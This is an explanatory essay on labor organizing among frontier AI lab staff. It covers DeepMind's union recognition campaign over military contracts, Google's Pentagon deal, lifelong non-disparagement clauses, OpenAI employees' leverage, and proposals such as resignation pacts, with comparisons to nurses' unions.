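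A similar dispute has reached the courts in Britain. An AI engineer handed out flyers at DeepMind's London offices that read "Is your paycheck worth this?" and emailed colleagues urging them to unionize. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that he lost his job in September 2025 after meetings with a manager. Google concluded that he had resigned, which he denies. His lawyers argue that Google discriminated against him for his belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes, and that he was acting as a whistleblower. He told the legal campaign group Foxglove, "Google fired me for stating the obvious" (*Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*, 2026). Google disputes his account.

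### The Pentagon deal of April 2026

Staff also acted without a union in their largest recent attempt to stop a military contract. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, began an internal campaign after Homeland Security officers killed at least two people in January 2026. As Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. By then the Pentagon was pressing AI companies for deals with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Turner shifted to trying to keep Google out of one.

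In late April, more than 600 employees sent Pichai the letter against classified work. Almost immediately, news broke that Google had signed a contract allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Breese reports that the permitted uses include mission planning and weapons targeting. Turner resigned after the contract became public.

The 2018 protesters had advantages that the 2026 signers lacked. They made up about 5% of the workforce, whereas the 600 signers were about 0.3% of Alphabet's staff (the share at DeepMind was probably higher). They also had months to build support before Google had to decide whether to renew the Maven contract, while the 2026 letter became public a day before the deal did. Maven was a small contract when Google gave it up. Google now has a much larger defense business to protect, so a petition as large as the 2018 one might not work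 today.

### The campaign for recognition at DeepMind

British unions had been trying to organize Google before any of this. In August 2024 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, one of the country's largest unions, launched a joint campaign for recognition across Google UK. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* mentions the mass layoffs of 2023, reorganizations, pay and disciplinary procedures, but not weapons. In November 2025 the CAC published papers on an application covering Google UK. The application evidently failed, because Google said six months later that it had no recognized union in the UK.

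The DeepMind campaign grew out of the ethical complaints:

- In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join the CWU. They objected to the loss of the weapons pledge and to Google's work for Israel.
- On 5 May 2026, a week after the Pentagon deal, the CWU and Unite asked management to recognize them at DeepMind. The CWU said the staff wanted "an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military", as quoted in Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).
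- On 19 May Google refused, but it offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-funded conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).
- On 12 November the unions applied to the CAC to order recognition.
- On 1 December Steinhorn reported that staff would vote "soon". She gave no date, and there was no public sign that the CAC had ordered a ballot.

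Before the May request, the CWU balloted its members at DeepMind, and 98% backed it. The union has not said how many people that was, so the result shows that members were united but not how much support the union has among the rest of the staff. A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize". That was also true, because nobody had balloted the whole workforce.

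Reports differ on how large that workforce is. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives "over 1,000" for the London offices in May, Fortune gives around 1,000, and Steinhorn gives 1,200 in December. The figures probably differ because of rounding, and perhaps some hiring in between. The official figure will depend on which jobs the bargaining unit includes. If all 300 people in the 2025 report did join, they would make up a quarter of a unit of 1,200, which is enough to apply to the CAC but too few for recognition without a ballot.

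### Pay, hours and holidays

Google has avoided negotiating over the right to refuse and the ethics oversight body that DeepMind staff want. When Google turned the unions down in May, a spokesperson said it had declined "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Organizers told Steinhorn that management first argued that unions were undemocratic and now argues that staff may bargain only over hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts and technologies they work on.

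Google is largely right about what a CAC order would cover, as the unions know. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* requests bargaining only on pay, hours and holidays, and the campaign's FAQ includes whether that is "too limiting". But a union that had won a ballot could raise the ethical demands whenever it met management over pay, and Google would then have to weigh the consequences of refusing.

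Organizers have threatened "research strikes", in which staff would temporarily stop work on core products and research, including the Gemini models, according to JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize*. This would put pressure on Google where it competes with other labs, though a strike over ethics might not have legal protection. No research strike had been reported by the start of December. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind engineer who took part in the union drive, told Steinhorn that she was not saying a strike was close.

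Meanwhile, another union, Prospect, announced on 2 November 2026 that Google had agreed to let it speak to employees across the UK about joining (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The offices include King's Cross in London, according to Stan. Unions had gained a legal right to seek such access three days earlier, so Google may have agreed only to what the CAC could have imposed. The agreement does not give Prospect the right to bargain for the members it recruits.

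### Sofia Liguori and the lifelong ban on criticism

Liguori joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She learned about Nimbus while on maternity leave. After returning in August 2025, she wrote to her team asking how they could do "AI for good" without talking about Nimbus. Breese reports that a senior manager turned down her request to discuss it at a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and those containing the word "genocide" disappeared because of a policy against "aggressive language".

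One of the 600 who signed the letter to Pichai, a Google DeepMind engineer, stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She formally resigned on 20 October 2026.

Her contract barred her from criticizing Google for the rest of her life, but she did so in interviews with the BBC and others. She told Breese she was more afraid of being sued by Google than of being fired. Other British employees checked their contracts and found the same clause. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it, and some compared the company to the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*. One told the Washington Post that even if Google could not enforce the clause, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced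 From Telling the Public the Truth*).

The clause was never fully enforceable, because British law voids a contract term to the extent that it would stop someone from making a protected whistleblowing report. But whistleblower law would probably not protect a former employee who simply says that Google should not sell AI to armies, because that is an opinion.

In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize it after they leave. A spokesperson said Google had also removed the lifelong ban from contracts for new hires, and pointed to internal channels for safety concerns, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Staff do not want to rely on the assurance alone and have asked the company to remove the clause from existing contracts. Steinhorn reported on 1 December that Google was considering amending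 those contracts.

This is the clearest concession DeepMind staff have won since the campaign began, and it came within weeks of one engineer's resignation. The unions had no agreement that let them demand it. The drive for recognition may still have helped, since Google had reason to avoid angering staff shortly before a possible vote. Organizers also told Steinhorn that the bad publicity after Liguori left had made management more cautious in opposing the union. The concession leaves in place the contracts she resigned over, Google's deals with Israel and the Pentagon.

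## Can highly paid lab staff organize, and would they press for caution?

DeepMind's London staff have shown that well-paid AI researchers will join a union over what their employer sells. But most frontier lab employees work in the United States, where strikers have weaker protection and a fired employee can lose both a visa and a fortune in shares.

### Equity, visas and strikes

The LessWrong post on unionizing safety employees was pessimistic because its author doubted that researchers would give up millions of dollars in unvested equity, or that those on work visas would risk dismissal. The post also cited the rules that exclude supervisors and let employers permanently replace strikers. Matt Bruenig, a labor lawyer, disagreed with most of the post in an X thread in October 2026, and the author added a note saying that Bruenig had made a union seem more possible.

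Equity discourages staff from resigning much more than it discourages them from joining a union. Suppose an engineer is one year into a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years. She loses $3 million if she resigns, but if she strikes for two months and the company pauses vesting, she still gets that money two months late. Her main fear is that the company will fire her for organizing. That would be illegal, but a labor case can take years.

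Even vested shares can tie people to a company. OpenAI's staff could sell theirs only when the company arranged a sale, and until 2024 its exit paperwork let it cancel the vested shares of anyone who left without signing a release.

One commenter on the post replied that union contracts already deal with many of these problems. At a lab, the commenter's proposals might work like this:

- Shares would keep vesting during a strike, and a dismissed employee would keep part of an unvested grant. The union could also ask for cash or a share of profits in place of some equity.
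- An immigration clause would give visa holders longer notice of dismissal. A worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled staff, usually has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor. (Joining a strike does not in itself end the worker's legal status.)
- A strike fund, built up from dues, would replace some of the lost pay.

Except for the strike fund, these terms require a contract, so the first organizers would have to do without them. They could at least afford good lawyers, since 500 members each paying 1% of a $400,000 salary would raise $2 million a year.

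Few people in American computing belong to a union. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), 3.7% of employees in computer and mathematical jobs were members in 2025, about 239,000 out of 6.5 million, compared with 5.9% across the private sector. Full-time union members in computing earned a median of $1,665 a week, against $2,045 for non-union workers, whereas union members earn more in the workforce as a whole. Organizers therefore have no pay premium to advertise, although the gap doesn't show that unions lower pay, because the two groups may work for very different employers.

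Tim Newman of the advocacy group TechEquity says high wages and perks gave tech workers an "illusion of protection" that layoffs are now shattering (Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026)). Gizmodo's *It seems like a great time for Meta and Amazon devs* puts more weight on how aggressively tech companies look for organizers and try to stop them. Both are plausible explanations for why tech workers have not organized more, and money has kept people at an AI lab despite their concerns before. Obsolete recounts that in 2017 DeepMind's founders, worried about what Google would do with their inventions, tried to break away from the company, but stayed after Google raised pay and share awards for them and their staff.

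High pay does not rule out a union, however. Airline pilots and professional athletes have strong unions, and Boeing's engineers and technicians struck for 40 days in 2000. But those unions bargain mainly over pay and conditions, and such concerns may also draw more lab staff to a union than AI risk does. At Meta, workers unhappy with the company's push into AI have been joining a branch of the Communication Workers Union. *Tech workers are fighting against Silicon Valley's AI push*, published by Tech Policy Press, quotes one organizer as saying that the next stage was to grow "from hundreds to thousands". A union that grows this way would have more power, but members who joined to save their jobs might not want to use it to press for safety.

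### How much leverage staff have

Top AI researchers are scarce. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep these researchers.

OpenAI's staff used this leverage in 2026 against Leading the Future, a political network that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding. In May, employees pressed the company's head of global affairs to clarify OpenAI's links to the network, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the network. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that by July seven employees had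 given more than $215,000 of their own money to a rival group that backs candidates who favor tighter safety rules. At the end of September, news broke that Brockman had dropped plans to donate another $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff with his decision.

Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward supporting some of it, including an auditing bill in California. Her other sources said that executives were adapting to a public backlash anyway, so it is hard to know how much difference the staff made. The concessions did not require OpenAI to delay a model. The company dismissed the three safety researchers in the same week as the news about Brockman.

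Even when one company turns down work, a rival may take it. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were soon reported to be negotiating for the arrangement it had rejected. Nearly a thousand employees, most of them at Google, signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," urging both companies to resist the Pentagon's pressure (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Both companies made deals with the Pentagon anyway.

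Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, replies that the rivals' employees have leverage too, and that one refusal sets an example for others. But the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier, so staff would have to win at every capable lab. *Unions for AI safety* proposes a union that bargains with several labs at once. In the United States, companies bargain jointly only if they all agree to, and both American and British law restrict strikes in support of another company's workers.

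Lovely worries that staff will lose their leverage once AI can do their research. In May 2026, he noted growing talk that this could happen within the year, though he expected it to take longer. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a LessWrong post, applies the argument to safety staff, whose threat to leave works only if the lab cannot replace them. It warns that safety talent may stay scarce for only another 12 to 18 months.

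That is a problem for anyone planning a conventional union, because a first contract in the United States commonly takes more than a year to negotiate after the union vote. Staff who started now might reach an agreement just as their leverage ran out. A contract signed in time could preserve some of their gains, but a right to refuse work means little if software can do the work. The argument therefore supports quicker methods, such as joint letters and the informal groups that Scott Alexander recommends. Lovely does not expect any of these methods to stop the companies from automating human work. He thinks staff have more influence over decisions like the Pentagon contracts.

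### Would staff choose caution?

Lab employees' strongest show of collective power so far came in November 2023, when OpenAI staff demanded Altman's return and prevailed over a board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of profit. Fortune (2023) reported that signers of the staff's letter threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave. The staff also had money at stake, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

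The board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and the interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, said that no specific disagreement about safety was behind Altman's removal. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, helped remove him and then signed the letter himself. The employees were choosing between a leader they knew and directors who would not explain their decision, so their choice should not be read as a vote against safety. The episode does show that staff can act together within days, and that they may use this power to protect the company's leadership.

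The July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier* is better evidence of caution. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, and Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. The OpenAI signers are probably less than a tenth of the company's current staff, whereas over 90% of its staff at the time signed the 2023 letter.

But management also backed the petition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone. An employee who holds that view could sign the petition and still vote against a strike to delay her own company's next model.

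Commenters on *Unions for AI safety* raised the same doubt. One, who had talked to a couple of people at labs, thought researchers might want to go as fast as their managers or faster, because they enjoy the work, hope to change the world or own equity. The commenter recalled reports of people leaving Google for companies like OpenAI because Google was too cautious for them. The post's author replied that unions have a long tradition of slowing or stopping work for safety, and knew of no union that had pushed to go faster.

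American construction unions lobbied for the Keystone XL oil pipeline because it would have employed their members. One commenter observed that workers often act on dangers to themselves but much less often on harms such as air pollution. An AI catastrophe would kill lab employees along with everyone else, but if they think it unlikely or distant, it will feel to them more like pollution than like an unsafe machine.

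The post's author replied that staff need not be more cautious than shareholders. Having to bargain with a union may be enough to slow management down, since decisions take longer when two parties must agree. This would work if a launch required the union's consent, but American labor law leaves product decisions to the employer, so the company could launch while the talks continued.

Self-interest may favor caution about automated AI research. Researchers who fear that AI will replace them have a reason to slow this development, which the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories want to be able to pace. A union could bargain over job losses from automation, as unions often do, even if most members cared more about their salaries than about losing control of AI. But members' equity also gives them a reason to want automation, because it could make the company far more valuable.

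A more basic objection is that unions are cartels. One commenter on the LessWrong post compared workers who bargain together to companies that fix prices, and weakly favored banning both. Others asked about fishers who agree to limit their catch so the lake doesn't run out. The commenter accepted that restraint can be justified when it prevents harm to outsiders, but preferred a tax on fish. By that reasoning, a union could be justified if it benefited the public by slowing dangerous work where government had failed to act, but not if it only raised researchers' pay.

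US antitrust law largely exempts unions, but in *Allen Bradley v. Local 3* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the exemption did not cover an arrangement between an electrical workers' union and New York employers to shut out equipment made elsewhere. A pact between a union and several labs to delay their models might face a similar challenge.

### What nurses' unions do for patients

Hospitals offer some of the best evidence on whether unions help people outside the workplace. *The Effect of Registered Nurses' Unions on Heart-Attack Mortality* (Ash and Seago, 2004) compared California hospitals with and without a nurses' union. After adjusting for differences between patients and between hospitals, it found that heart-attack mortality was 5.5% lower where nurses had a union. The working-paper version, *Do Unionized Registered Nurses Reduce AMI Mortality?*, puts the gap at 0.8 percentage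 points against an average of 14.6%, or about 8 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

Better hospitals might be more likely to have unions. Ash and Seago tested for hidden differences of this kind and got much the same result. A later study by the economist Arindrajit Dube and co-authors compared hospitals where nurses had voted to unionize with hospitals where they had voted not to. Most of the outcomes the study examined improved after a union won, and the gains appeared within two years.

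Strikes had the opposite effect. Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner studied nurses' strikes in New York State between 1984 and 2004, comparing patients admitted during a strike with those admitted at other times and to other hospitals. Their 2010 working paper found that strikes raised in-hospital deaths by 19.4% and readmissions within 30 days by 6.5%. Their 2012 article revised these figures to 18.3% and 5.7%. Both sides of the argument over unions have used the result. Labor Relations Ink's *Are Healthcare Unions Deadly?* (2010) asked whether unions should have access to hospital staff, while the Minnesota Nurses Association's *RN Strikes and Patient Safety* cited the deaths to rebut hospitals that play down the effect of a strike.

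The benefit of a union probably carries over only weakly from nursing to AI. Nurses and patients often want the same things, such as enough staff on a ward, and nurses can bargain over them. Nurses also quickly see when care goes wrong. An engineer may never learn whether her model harmed anyone, and her employer may not have to discuss measures that would protect the public, such as delaying a launch.

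The finding on strikes is more useful because it shows what can happen when the people who keep others safe walk out and the service continues. If safety evaluators struck alone, a lab could keep releasing models with fewer checks. A strike by the researchers who make models more capable would delay new ones, but somebody would still have to watch the models already in use. A lab union could exempt staff who monitor models and respond to incidents from strikes. It could also promise advance notice, such as the ten days American law requires of hospital unions.

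The "research strikes" threatened at DeepMind partly fit this model, since staff would hold back only major improvements. But the Guardian, as quoted in Obsolete, reports that strikers would keep making minor updates to avoid detection. This would make the strike a covert slowdown, which neither American nor British law protects.

### A pact to resign

The LessWrong post proposed a public pact as a more realistic alternative to a union. Employees would sign a single agreement to resign if their company crossed certain red lines, and the company would know how many had signed. A trusted third party could keep the names secret and judge whether the company had crossed a line.

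Software could do part of this job. The author pointed to Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault that uses encryption to keep reports secret until enough people have named the same attacker. A similar system could hide the signatories of a pact until, say, 200 had joined. Job applicants could also learn from the number of signatories, since a lab that advertised its commitment to safety would look less convincing if none of its safety staff had signed.

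Choosing the red lines is the hard part. If they are too mild, management will not believe that people would give up millions of dollars over them. If they are too severe, the company may cross them only when it is too late for resignations to help. Free riding is a problem here too, since the engineer with $3 million unvested would do best to stay while everyone else leaves. A rule that nobody resigns unless 200 do would spare her from leaving alone, but she would still be tempted to stay. To counter that temptation, each signatory could put down a large deposit and forfeit it by staying.

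The author expected a company that cared little about safety to look for loopholes. Suppose the red line is releasing a model that has failed a test for dangerous capabilities. The company could rewrite the test, call the release a limited preview or use the model only internally. The third party would have to decide whether the company had crossed the line, probably without access to the evidence. The company could also offer likely signatories better pay. It could dismiss those it identified, since Section 7 probably doesn't protect a pact about model releases. If the pact took effect, the lab would lose the employees who cared most about safety.

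Visa holders would need new employers. The author suggested that nonprofits could hire them, saying that nonprofits are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas. Only some are, but a worker already counted under the cap can usually change employers without being counted again. The nonprofit would need real jobs for them, perhaps dozens at once, because US law does not allow it to sponsor people for pretend work.

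In 2023, OpenAI staff made a similar threat, and it worked. Microsoft had guaranteed them jobs, almost all their colleagues had signed, and anyone could check whether the board had reinstated Altman, their main demand. People who resign to slow AI down are unlikely to get such an offer from another technology company. But they could make their demand just as easy to check by agreeing to resign only over events that the company cannot redefine, such as the cancellation of an outside audit it had publicly promised. Such a pact would be harder to evade, but it would not cover dangers that only people inside the company can see.
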